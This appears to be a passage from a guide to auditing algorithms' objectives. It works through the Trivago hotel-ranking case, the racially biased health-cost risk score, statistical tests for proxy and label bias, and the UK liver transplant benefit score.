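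Elon Musk promised in July 2026 to open X's whole codebase after a security review and to invite outsiders to check that the running system matches it (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026). This check could establish that the published weights are the ones in use, but an auditor would still have to ask which measure X used to choose them.

### Trivago in court

Trivago compares hotel prices from different booking sites. Its Australian television advertisements said the site made it easy to find "the ideal hotel for the best price", and for each hotel the site displayed one offer in large green type. Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued Trivago for misleading consumers. The Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020) sets out the evidence on the ranking algorithm.

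Each side called a computer scientist, Bajanov for the regulator and Parkes for Trivago. They had the source code, written descriptions of the algorithm, and data from three dates and four cities, and they agreed on how the algorithm worked. It gave every offer a composite score based on the room price and the fee the booking site would pay Trivago for each click, and put the highest-scoring offer in the top position. A "priority modifier" adjusted the fee. The algorithm also discarded offers whose fee was too low, or whose expected revenue (the predicted click rate multiplied by the adjusted fee) fell below a minimum. It could therefore exclude a low-priced room because Trivago would earn too little from it.

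The experts also agreed that in 66.8 per cent of listings a more expensive offer took the top position over a cheaper one. In 95.9 per cent of those cases, the advertiser in the top position paid a higher fee than the advertiser with the cheapest offer. The top offer was within 1 per cent of the cheapest in 63.1 per cent of listings, but it cost over 10 per cent more in about one listing in nine. The data included offers that Trivago had filtered out, so these figures don't describe exactly what consumers saw.

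The experts disagreed about which input mattered more:

| Expert and question | Importance of room price | Importance of fee per click |
|---|---|---|
| Bajanov: which differences between the actual offers explain who won? | 0.7–1.0% | 52.9–59.2% |
| Parkes: how much would changing an input alter who won? | 45.5–60.0% | 33.8–44.8% |

Bajanov trained a model to predict the winning offers from the data. Parkes changed the inputs and ran them through Trivago's own algorithm. Parkes compared the market to flats in his neighbourhood, where rents are so similar that natural light seems to decide which flat people choose. Rent still matters, because nobody would look at a flat that cost far more than the others. By his account, the fee only broke ties between offers at similar prices. The judge doubted that "tie-breaker" was the right word when the winning offer was substantially more expensive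 than the cheapest one.

He did not choose between the methods, since each answered a different question and the fee was a very significant factor even on Parkes's figures. An auditor should report both. Parkes's approach shows what the algorithm responds to, and Bajanov's shows what separates winners from losers among the offers it actually receives. Reporting only one of these percentages as "the weight of price" could mislead readers.

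The case also shows the value of questioning staff. Trivago described one component, the landing page score, as a measure of the quality of a booking site's web page. The company did not call any employee to testify to this, and neither expert could examine how Trivago calculated the score, so the judge refused to accept that the score worked as described.

The trial judge found that Trivago had misled consumers. The law firm HWL Ebsworth quotes his finding that the algorithm did not use the offers' non-price attributes to determine the score, so Trivago could not argue that more expensive rooms had ranked higher because they were better. Trivago lost its appeal, and a court later ordered it to pay A$44.7 million, according to ACCC's *Trivago loses appeal after misleading consumers over hotel ads* and ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*.

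### Inferring the objective from behaviour

If the operator refuses to hand over documents or no longer has them, the auditor can experiment on the system, starting by varying one input at a time. On a price comparison site, that could mean lowering one room's price by 1 per cent while keeping its fee, its photographs and all rival offers the same. If the auditor can't control the inputs, they can look for pairs of real cases that differ in only one respect.

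*Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2021) sets out a formal test for social media platforms. The auditor runs the platform's algorithm on two inputs, such as two users who are identical except for sexual orientation, and estimates the statistical pattern behind each feed. The platform fails if the patterns differ by more than a threshold, set so that chance alone would exceed it only, say, 5 per cent of the time. This test can enforce a rule that advertisements must not depend on sexual orientation. But it works whatever the platform maximises, so a failure shows that the input affects the feed without identifying the objective.

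To get closer, the auditor fits a substitute score, a formula of their own that reproduces the system's choices. They record the features of many ranked items and look for weights that give the higher-placed item in each pair the higher score. A common way to do this assumes that

P(A ranks above B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S_A − S_B))

where S_A and S_B are the substitute scores. The software adjusts the weights until the observed rankings are as probable as possible. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

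This simple form suits a system that scores items separately, as X's ranking model does. The Trivago score was harder to imitate because it also used the lowest and highest prices in the listing, so a new offer could change the scores of the others. Bajanov still reconstructed the score before he received some of Trivago's weights. On two of the three dates, his reconstruction and the real weights both gave room price the largest effect on the score. But he knew what the inputs were, and an outsider often would not.

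Finally, the auditor tests the substitute on cases that weren't used to build it, preferably from other dates, places and price ranges. A substitute tested only on a random portion of the original data may do well by reproducing patterns that held for just one week.

### Why behaviour cannot settle the question

A substitute score can predict every new case correctly and still have the wrong objective. Suppose one auditor thinks a feed maximises comments and another thinks it maximises reading time:

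| Post | P(comment) | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.030 | 3 |
| D | 0.020 | 2 |
| E | 0.010 | 1 |
| F, a long film | 0.005 | 4 |

Both theories predict the same order for C, D and E, so testing a thousand similar posts would not distinguish between them. Testing F does, because F comes last if the feed maximises comments and first if it maximises time. The auditor would need to think of trying a long film. The distinction matters because the operator should make very different changes depending on which theory is correct.

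Some objectives produce the same results on every available test. For example, if an operator sells a fixed number of advertisements per minute, ranking by time spent and ranking by advertising revenue produce the same feed. The feeds differ once the operator starts charging more for advertisements beside certain topics, which may not happen until after the audit is over.

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) studies how to work out an agent's rewards from its actions, and shows that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. One such function gives zero reward for everything, which makes every action equally good. Researchers can exclude such answers by assuming, for example, that the observed choice should be clearly better than the alternatives, but they can't derive those assumptions from the behaviour itself.

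*Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that if an agent may make mistakes, an observer has to infer both its goal and how competently it pursues that goal. A system that fills a feed with quarrels may be optimising for comments and predicting them well, or optimising for worthwhile posts and predicting them badly. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some of the simplest explanations are clearly wrong, such as that the agent never makes mistakes.

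The two papers concern agents whose goals nobody can look up, but an AI system has code, settings and people who chose them. An auditor with access to these can often rule out most rival explanations. Without access, the auditor should limit the finding to what the tests support. If raising the fee moved an offer up in nine tests out of ten, the auditor can report that result, but the claim that the site maximises its revenue is still a hypothesis. The result may be enough for a regulator if the operator has told the public that fees make no difference.

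### Signs of a failed reconstruction

Several signs suggest that the auditor has the objective wrong, even if the formula looks plausible:

- Recomputed scores differ from logged ones in a pattern. If only posts from unfollowed accounts score too high, the auditor has probably missed a discount.
- The substitute score works on the data used to fit it but fails in another month or city.
- The fitted weights change greatly, or even change sign, when the auditor uses a different sample. This often happens when two inputs rise and fall together, so the data can't show which one matters.
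- The operator changes a weight and the ranking doesn't move as the reconstruction predicts.
- The operator has repeatedly launched versions that lowered the quantity it supposedly maximises.
- An important component rests only on the company's description, as the landing page score did.

Mismatches confined to one kind of case usually point to a missing rule, which the auditor can look for in the code and settings. Launches that make no sense suggest that the auditor has the wrong launch measure and should interview the people who approved them. If two objectives still fit all the evidence, the auditor should report both, describe a case in which they would lead to different outputs, and ask the operator to run it.

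## Testing whether the target matches the purpose

An accuracy test compares a model's predictions with its own target, so it cannot reveal that the target is wrong. For that, the auditor needs a second measure that is closer to the system's purpose. The procedure has six steps:

1. Name the construct.
2. Name the target.
3. Find measures of the construct that don't depend on the target.
4. Compare groups of people who have the same score.
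5. Retrain the model on other targets.
6. Count who each version would select.

The standard example is the hospital risk score that predicted medical costs, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. American health systems use this commercial product to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, objective and scores as well as the patients' later medical records, a combination that outsiders rarely get.

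### Naming the construct and the target

The algorithm's stated purpose was to predict complex health needs, so the construct was a patient's need for care in the coming year. The target was the patient's total medical costs that year, which the model predicted from the previous year's insurance claims. Race was not an input. The target can also differ from the purpose in a feed that treats engagement as a sign of what users value, or in a liver-allocation score that counts no more than five years of survival.

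Health systems also assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme. The auditor should write this assumption down, because if it is false, the programme would select the wrong patients even with a perfect measure of need.

An operator can object that the choice of construct is a value judgement. Care management programmes exist partly to save money, so a health system might want to find the patients who will cost most. The team's early summary, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions*, accepts that cost was a sensible objective for hospitals and insurers, but calls "the algorithm's objective function itself" the root cause of the bias.

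The auditor can answer this objection without choosing the construct for the operator. If the operator says the system finds patients in need, the auditor tests it against need. If the operator says the aim is to save money, total cost may still be the wrong target. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, these programmes work mainly by preventing crises that lead to emergency visits and hospital stays, not by lowering costs across the board. A model meant to save money should therefore predict those avoidable costs.

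### Comparing people with the same score

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

As their main measure of health, the researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the year that the score covered. Their test for bias was whether

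E[H | R = r, Black] = E[H | R = r, White]

where H is the health measure, R is the score and E is the average. If the equation holds at every score r, Black and White patients with the same score are equally sick on average. With cost in place of H, the equation tests whether the model predicts its own target equally well for both groups.

| Patients compared | Measure | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
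| At the median score | Cost that year | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| In the top 5 per cent of scores | Cost that year | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| At the 97th percentile | Active chronic conditions | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm roughly passed the test for cost but failed it for health. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic conditions than White patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients with the same scores.

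Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases reduce the care Black patients get. Suppose that each condition adds $2,000 to a patient's costs and that Black patients cost $1,800 less at every level of illness. White patients with four conditions and Black patients with an average of 4.9 would then both cost $8,000, and a model that predicted costs perfectly would give them the same score.

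Overall averages would have hidden the disparity, which shows up only among patients with the same score. Black patients in the study were sicker than White patients, so on average they cost more ($8,442 a year against $7,540) and had slightly higher scores.

Chronic conditions are a proxy too. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) concede in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health organisations and regulators, that patients have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis or a blood pressure reading, so barriers to care also distort these measures. Here, the distortion probably made the disparity look smaller than it was, because it would hide illness among people who get less care. The researchers recommend checking several measures. Using several helps most if their faults differ. For example, laboratory results depend less on a doctor's judgement than diagnoses do.

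Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, work out when one proxy can expose bias in another, and conclude that their approach needs at least one unbiased proxy. Using a synthetic version of the hospital's data, they also trained two cost models, one with race as an input and one without. Adding race evened out the two groups' costs at the 55th percentile but widened the gap in chronic conditions. An operator that measured fairness by cost alone would have recorded the change as an improvement.

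### Retraining and counting who is selected

Obermeyer and colleagues next trained three models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their target. For each model, the table shows the share of each outcome accounted for by the 3 per cent of patients it ranked highest, and the percentage of those patients who were Black.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients |
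|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Out of every 1,000 patients selected, 141 would be Black under the cost model and 267 under the chronic-conditions model. But switching to the chronic-conditions model would reduce the selected group's share of all costs from 16.5 to 12.1 per cent. The auditor can show both comparisons to whoever has authority over the programme's purpose. The auditor should also count how many patients appear on one list but not the other, because patients of the same race can replace one another without changing the group's racial make-up.

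The study's best-known figure, a rise in the share of Black patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation, not a retrained model. The researchers took the patients whom the original algorithm placed above the 97th percentile and replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients from below the threshold, stopping when the next two patients to be swapped were equally healthy. The swaps relied on patients' actual health during the year, which nobody could have known when the scores were calculated. The 46.5 per cent figure therefore indicates the size of the disparity, but the 26.7 per cent figure is a better guide to what a new target might achieve.

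The team's other headline result, an 84 per cent reduction in bias, refers to the gap in active chronic conditions between Black and White patients with equal scores. After hearing about the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more of these conditions. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a new target that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758. This reduction doesn't show how many more Black patients would enter the programme, or whether anyone's health would improve. The new target included health, so it was also likely to do better on a health measure. An auditor should repeat the comparison with measures left out of the target, such as blood pressure.

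The hospital's records show that its doctors corrected little of the disparity, if any. Operators often argue that staff, not the algorithm, make the final decision. UnitedHealth Group, whose product this was, called the algorithm "just one of many data elements", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent, a difference well within chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised it to 26.9 per cent.

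### How the company and regulators responded

On 25 October 2019, New York's superintendent of financial services and its health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive about the algorithm, Impact Pro. They told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or else stop using it, Government Technology reported. They also called the results unlawful in New York whether or not they were intentional, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

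UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed its model was highly predictive of cost. This was true, but the fault had escaped notice because the model predicted cost well. A regulator who gets such an answer should ask for the same comparison on a measure of what the model is meant to capture.

Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that the researchers were working with the developer on a solution at the time. They described the work as unpaid and hoped to include the improvements in a future version. A successful experiment does not prove that patients now get scores from a corrected model, so an auditor should ask for the target and test results of the version in use.

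Another vendor, Milliman (2020), applied the study's definition of bias to two of its own models for Medicare patients and reported no sign of racial bias. The company has an interest in that result, but a regulator with the same data could check it.

### The Playbook as a procedure

The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* extends this method from a single algorithm to a whole organisation in four stages. The organisation first lists every algorithm it uses, including simple scoring rules, and makes a senior manager responsible for the list. It then screens the algorithms for bias, retrains or withdraws the faulty ones, and sets up documentation and regular audits to prevent new faults.

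Screening begins with a table of constructs and targets, which the guide calls "ideal" and "actual" targets. Staff may not know the target. In one of the guide's examples, a team leader can only say that a "risk engine" predicts risk, and the developer's promotional material reveals that it predicts costs. Some of the guide's other entries are:

| System | Construct | Target | Why they may differ |
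|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources the patient is likely to use | Use of resources varies with race and insurance |
| Clinic scheduling | Deliberately missing an appointment | Missing an appointment for any reason | Some groups face more obstacles to attending |
| Grading knee X-rays | Severity of osteoarthritis | Severity that a radiologist sees | Radiologists miss some causes of pain in underserved groups |

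For each high-risk entry, the organisation plots the average value of a construct measure against percentiles of the score, with a separate line and 95 per cent confidence intervals for each group. If the lines separate, people with the same score have different average needs across groups. If the chart is unclear, a statistical test can compare the groups at the threshold that decides who gets help.

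The comparison also has to suit the decision. Places in a care management programme are scarce, so giving one to a patient who doesn't need it deprives another who does. In an emergency department, a first assessment takes little time, but missing a critical condition can be fatal. An audit of triage should therefore concentrate on how many critical cases the system misses in each group.

If retraining is impossible, the guide recommends collecting better data or suspending the algorithm. It also suggests that regulators use the table to decide which algorithms to investigate first. The guide claims that wrong targets are far more common than poor performance on the right ones, but it bases this on its authors' work with dozens of organisations rather than a representative survey.

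### Testing for an impermissible target

An auditor may have several permissible proxies for the construct but no good reason to trust any one of them. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) offers a test for this situation. A measure has discriminant validity if it doesn't capture something it shouldn't. For example, a questionnaire about depression should predict depression better than it predicts anxiety. The test checks whether a model predicts an impermissible outcome, such as race, as well as or better than it predicts the permissible proxies.

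The auditor first converts the model's score into a probability for each outcome, using cases set aside for the purpose. This step, called Platt scaling, fits a separate S-shaped curve for each outcome. The auditor then calculates a loss for each person and outcome, which grows as the probability gets further from what actually happened. With one permissible proxy, the difference for person i is

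Δᵢ = loss on the impermissible outcome − loss on the permissible proxy

The null hypothesis is that the average difference is zero or less, which means that the model predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well. The alternative is that the average is above zero. The test statistic is

W = Σ sign(Δᵢ) × rank(|Δᵢ|)

and a large positive W is evidence against the null hypothesis. With several permissible proxies, the auditor ranks all the losses for each person and averages the rank of the impermissible outcome. They then shuffle the outcomes within each person many times to find out how high that average could get by chance.

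Coston tried the test on a law school admissions model that used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. Adding either gender or race makes four outcomes, so the average rank under the null hypothesis is 2.5. The model passed on gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7 per cent of people and the best-predicted for only 2.4 per cent, with a p-value near 0. It failed on race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91 per cent of people, with a p-value near 1.

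The result for race needs care, because 93 per cent of the people in the data were white. After scaling, a score with no information about race would give everyone a 93 per cent probability of being white, and its average log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened) would be about 0.25. A score with no information about first-year grades, which split students roughly in half, would have a log loss of about 0.69. A model could therefore fail on race without containing any information about it.

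Coston's model does contain such information. Its AUROC, which does not depend on how common an outcome is, was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades. The difference in base rates matters more for a second model, which Coston trained to hide race. That model also failed the test, but it passed when she left out the scaling. She concludes that scaling recovers hidden racial information, though the difference in base rates could produce the same result.

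Coston also tested COMPAS, the reoffending score, with re-arrest within two years as the permissible proxy. The p-value for being under 25 was near 1, so the test could not establish that COMPAS predicts more than youth. The p-value for race was 0.0255, just above the 0.025 she required after allowing for the two tests. Among the highest-scoring tenth of defendants, 33 per cent were under 25 and 73 per cent were re-arrested, so unequal base rates may have affected the result for age too.

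A failed test is inconclusive, as Coston stresses, because the sample may be too small to show a real difference. A pass is also limited, because COMPAS could predict re-arrest better than race or age even if re-arrest were a poor measure of crime. Many crimes go undetected, and the police arrest some groups more readily than others.

Auditors can reduce the base-rate problem by choosing outcomes that are equally common. For the hospital algorithm, they could use being in the costliest tenth of patients as the impermissible outcome and being in the sickest tenth as the permissible one. They would then test whether the score identifies the sickest patients better than the costliest.

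### Correcting for mismeasured outcomes

Earlier decisions affect the outcomes that the auditor uses. A patient who joins a care management programme sees doctors more often, which can increase costs and diagnoses while preventing illness. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) re-analysed the hospital algorithm, treating cost as an imperfect test for medical need. Among patients outside the programme, cost had a false positive rate of 0.37 and a false negative rate of 0.39. The rates among enrolled patients were 0.64 and 0.13, so high costs were a much less reliable sign of need in that group.

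If an auditor knows these rates, they can correct for them. Let p be the true proportion of people in need, q the recorded proportion, α the false positive rate and β the false negative rate. Then

q = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p), so p = (q − α) / (1 − α − β)

Suppose half of the enrolled patients are truly in need. The records would show 75.5 per cent in need, and the formula would correct this to 50 per cent if it used the enrolled patients' own error rates. If it used the rates for the whole population, 0.37 and 0.38, it would give 154 per cent, which is impossible. Smaller mistakes in the rates would produce wrong but plausible answers.

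Guerdan and colleagues build a similar correction into model training. They train separately on people who did and did not get the intervention, adjust the penalty for each error using α and β, and give extra weight to people who received a decision that was unlikely for someone like them. If the error rates are unknown, their method can estimate them from two pieces of outside information, such as how common the condition really is and a group of patients who reliable tests have shown don't have it.

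In a simulation with 60,000 cases, the corrected model was right 73 to 75 per cent of the time when it had the true error rates, and 65 to 69 per cent when it had to estimate them. A model that ignored both measurement error and earlier decisions was right 47 to 56 per cent of the time. The method assumes that the records capture everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, but doctors often know things about patients that the records leave out. It also assumes that error rates are the same for everyone who received the same decision. In the hospital data, cost understated need more for Black patients, so an auditor would need separate error rates by race. Guerdan and colleagues note that other methods allow error rates to differ in this way.

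The same arithmetic applies when an auditor uses a language model to label cases, especially if they are looking for something rare. Suppose one post in 1,000 breaks a platform's rules, and the labelling model finds it but also wrongly flags one harmless post in 100. The measured rate would be about 11 times the true one. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that estimating a small false positive rate precisely takes many checked negatives, here harmless posts that people have reviewed.

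*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a correction for data that has no trustworthy labels. It uses at least three imperfect labels for each case, such as labels from different language models. The auditor should still check whether the labellers tend to make the same mistakes, since models trained on similar text may agree on a wrong answer.

Some gaps in the records call for new measurements. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* describes work with an organisation that wanted to help diabetic patients control their blood sugar. A common approach would have treated patients without a test result as if their blood sugar were low, although some had never been tested because they lacked access to a doctor. The organisation instead trained a model on tested patients only, used it to score everyone, and planned to send home testing kits to the untested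 patients with the highest predicted risk. In early results, the patients this approach identified were disproportionately people of colour and people from lower-income neighbourhoods.

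## Testing weights, time limits and missing rules

A system can predict the right thing and still rank people badly. Its formula may give sensible components the wrong weights, count outcomes over too short a period, or lack a rule that its designers took for granted. These flaws are hard to spot by reading the formula because each part looks reasonable on its own. The auditor has to run the formula on chosen cases and look for results that specialists would reject.

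Two organ transplant schemes show how such flaws arise and how long they can last. One ranks patients for donated livers in the United Kingdom, and the other for donated lungs in the United States. Both use statistical scores made up of survival estimates and fixed points, rather than large learned models.

### Four tests for a formula

The simplest way to test a known objective is to vary one input at a time, which can also help an auditor infer an unknown one. Before running the test, the auditor asks specialists whether increasing each input should raise or lower the score and records their answers, so that nobody can explain away a surprise later. In a medical urgency score, for example, worse kidney function should never make a patient look less urgent.

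A second test uses pairs of cases whose right order is obvious. Knox and colleagues devised sanity checks for the reward functions of automated vehicles (a reward function is an objective function for a system that learns by trial and error). In an invented example, a car earns 1 point for each kilometre it drives and loses 50 points for a collision.

| Trip | Points |
|---|---|
| Circles an empty car park for 500 km | 500 |
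| Drives 100 km, then collides | 50 |
| Drives 10 km to its destination safely | 10 |
| Stays parked | 0 |

Almost anyone would rank the safe trip first and the collision last, but the formula ranks the safe trip third and the collision second. Its penalty for a collision is too small, and it also lacks a rule that only progress towards the destination earns points.

The auditor can also work out what the weights imply about acceptable risk. Here, 50 kilometres of driving cancel out one collision, so a car that crashed every 60 kilometres would score better than one that stayed parked. If the operator would ground any car that crashed more than once in a million kilometres, the penalty should be a million points. Expressing the weight as an acceptable crash rate may well draw objections from people who would not have objected to a 50-point penalty.

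For the third test, the auditor reruns past decisions with different weights and time horizons, and counts how many decisions change and who gains or loses. For instance, the auditor might raise and lower each weight by a quarter. If hardly any decisions change, the exact weight matters little, but if many do, the operator should have a better reason for its choice than convenience. The auditor can also set a component to its average value for everyone. If the ranking stays almost the same, that component has little influence, whatever its weight.

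The last test is to simulate a whole population. When people compete for something scarce, one person's chances depend on everyone else's scores, so testing single cases cannot show who loses. The auditor takes a real waiting list from the past, along with the organs or places that became available, and uses the formula to allocate them one at a time. Each recipient leaves the list, and the rest wait, get sicker or die, according to a statistical model. The auditor then counts the outcomes for each group.

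The simulator needs its own checks. Under the old rules, it should roughly reproduce what really happened, and it should never produce an outcome the rules forbid.

These tests only require running a system on chosen inputs, so they also apply to learned models such as a feed's ranking model, though they take more work there. In a simple regression, one coefficient gives the effect of an input, but in a large learned model the effect can vary from case to case, so the auditor has to change the input in thousands of cases and examine the exceptions as well as the average. Some changes also create cases that never occur, such as a day-old account with ten years of posts, and the model's response to these means little. Simulation is harder too, because readers' habits, unlike patients' blood types, change in response to the system's output.

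### The UK liver score

Before 2018, the UK offered donated livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its patients according to need. On 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, introduced a national list for most adult patients. Its web page *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the purpose as placing each liver with the patient most likely to benefit. The organisation expected the scheme to increase the years of life gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list. The scheme covers livers donated after brain death, but centres still allocate livers from donors whose hearts have stopped.

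The ranking depends on the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS), which NHS Blood and Transplant defines in a 2021 methods paper, also titled *National Liver Offering Scheme*:

TBS = M2 − M1

M1 is how long the patient is likely to live over the next five years without a transplant, and M2 is how long they are likely to live over the same period with this particular liver. The compatible patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The calculation uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient, according to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

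Statisticians estimated M1 and M2 from the records of earlier patients, with separate models for patients with and without liver cancer. The first version of M1 used complete records for 3,859 patients without cancer and 660 with it.

### Why five years is too short

If S₁(t) is the probability that a patient is alive after t years with a transplant, and S₀(t) is the probability without one, the expected gain over a horizon of h years is

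G(h) = ∫₀ʰ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt

The liver score sets h at 5 years. The following figures are illustrative. A 30-year-old can expect to live for 3.5 of the next 5 years without a transplant and 4.5 with one. A 62-year-old can expect to live for 2.0 without a transplant and 4.5 with one. Over five years, the transplant adds 1.0 year for the 30-year-old and 2.5 years for the 62-year-old, so the 62-year-old gets the liver. Over a lifetime, though, it would add 29 years for the 30-year-old and 11.5 for the 62-year-old.

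| Horizon | Years gained, aged 30 | Years gained, aged 62 | Who ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.0 | 2.5 | 62-year-old |
| 10 years | 4.0 | 6.0 | 62-year-old |
| 15 years | 7.5 | 9.0 | 62-year-old |
| 20 years | 11.5 | 10.5 | 30-year-old |
| Lifetime | 29.0 | 11.5 | 30-year-old |

In this example, doubling or tripling the time limit would leave the order unchanged, because so much of the younger patient's gain comes decades later. An auditor who tried only a ten-year limit could wrongly conclude that the time limit didn't affect the order.

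NHS Blood and Transplant heard about this problem three years before the launch. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors usually diagnose in patients in their twenties or thirties. In *New Liver Offering Scheme Proposed*, written for the charity, Walmsley (2015) agreed in principle with ranking patients by benefit but objected that the five-year cap "underestimates the gain in life years" for younger patients.

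The designers chose five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available. Few patients stay on the list for more than two years without a transplant, so even a five-year estimate of M1 depends partly on assumptions, and a lifetime estimate would depend on them far more. The designers could still have simulated several time limits and published the effect on each age group.

The issue reached the public in November 2023, when the Financial Times reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient with several genetic conditions, including cystic fibrosis. According to Narayanan and colleagues, she discovered by accident that the score existed. She then used an online calculator, built by a surgeon who had studied the score, to see how the score treated younger patients. Doctors could not override the score, and patients could not appeal. One liver specialist told the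 newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

In 2024, researchers tested the effect of age using records of patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh, combined with synthetic data. They compared the score with UKELD, an older measure, based on blood tests, of how severe a patient's liver disease is.

| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
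|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by the older measure, but the older group's median score was almost twice as high. Older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely even with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the waiting list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. These results support a weaker claim than the specialist's, because some very ill younger patients could still reach the top of the list.

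The table also shows that one component of the score, predicted survival with a transplant (M2), has almost no effect. It differs by only 26 days between the age groups, while predicted survival without a transplant differs by 598. About 85 per cent of patients survive five years after a transplant, so M2 is about 4.5 years for most groups. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, although its designers had argued for replacing the old system mainly because the new one would also take account of survival after a transplant. Replacing M2 with its average would have revealed this before the launch.

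Whether the cap is a flaw depends on the scheme's purpose. If the only aim were to prevent deaths on the waiting list, the 62-year-old in the example should probably come first. But the scheme was also supposed to gain more years of life from each liver, and by that standard the score can rank patients in the wrong order.

### Cancer and predicted survival

The second flaw was in M1. Changing only a patient's diagnosis, from liver disease without cancer to liver disease with cancer, raised their predicted survival without a transplant and so lowered their expected benefit from one. In the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension during the Covid-19 pandemic, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score.

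Reading the formula would not have revealed this, because patients with cancer had their own model and so cancer had no coefficient to check. Each model could look sensible even though the two gave different results for the same patient. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the patients in the cancer data may have been younger or healthier in other ways.

The year in which the models assumed patients had joined the list may also have contributed. For every new patient, the models used the first year of the data, 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for those with it. NHS Blood and Transplant later found that changing the year moved the survival curve a great deal, so the choice could raise or lower the predicted survival of every cancer patient compared with everyone else.

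A surprising result may be correct. A reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' article cites a reply in The Lancet, by Raj and colleagues, arguing that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after early transplants because the cancer returns. More stable livers could justify a longer predicted survival on the waiting list, but they do not explain why the prediction should rise when the patient's blood results and age stay the same.

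A true pattern in the data can still mislead. Narayanan and colleagues describe a model that predicted fewer pneumonia complications for patients with asthma. The pattern held only because hospitals sent these patients to intensive care. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed intensive care, they would have withheld the treatment that kept those patients safe. When an input pushes the score in an unexpected direction, the auditor should ask what treatment people in the data received and whether the system's decisions would change it.

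### The 2022 update

In November 2019, after concerns about how few offers cancer patients were getting, the UK's Liver Advisory Group agreed to set up a working group on the estimates. The working group expanded the data for M1 from 4,827 to 8,393 registrations, kept only statistically significant factors, and placed new patients in the most recent group of years instead of the earliest. Where real data ran out, it used an assumed survival curve based on other registries and clinical knowledge.

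The working group ran 14 simulations with different data and settings, and compared them with the real allocation of livers between April 2018 and March 2019. For each simulation, it recorded three main outcomes:

- deaths and removals from the list because of worsening health, by type of disease;
- how often the patient at the top of the list had cancer;
- total years of life, on the list and after a transplant.

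None of these outcomes separated patients by age, so a simulation could look successful on all three even if younger patients kept losing out. The updated estimates took effect on 4 October 2022, more than four years after the launch, but kept the five-year horizon. Narayanan and colleagues note that a 2024 paper by the score's developers mentions the cap as a limitation but not its effect on younger patients.

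Smaller changes can also alter such a system. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) records that an update to the organisation's kidney and pancreas schemes on 11 September 2019 accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. For eight days, the change affected how many patients appeared on the list for each liver. In May 2023, after discussions in its monitoring committee, the organisation set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero for patients without cancer. An auditor with only the 2021 methods paper would not have known about either change.

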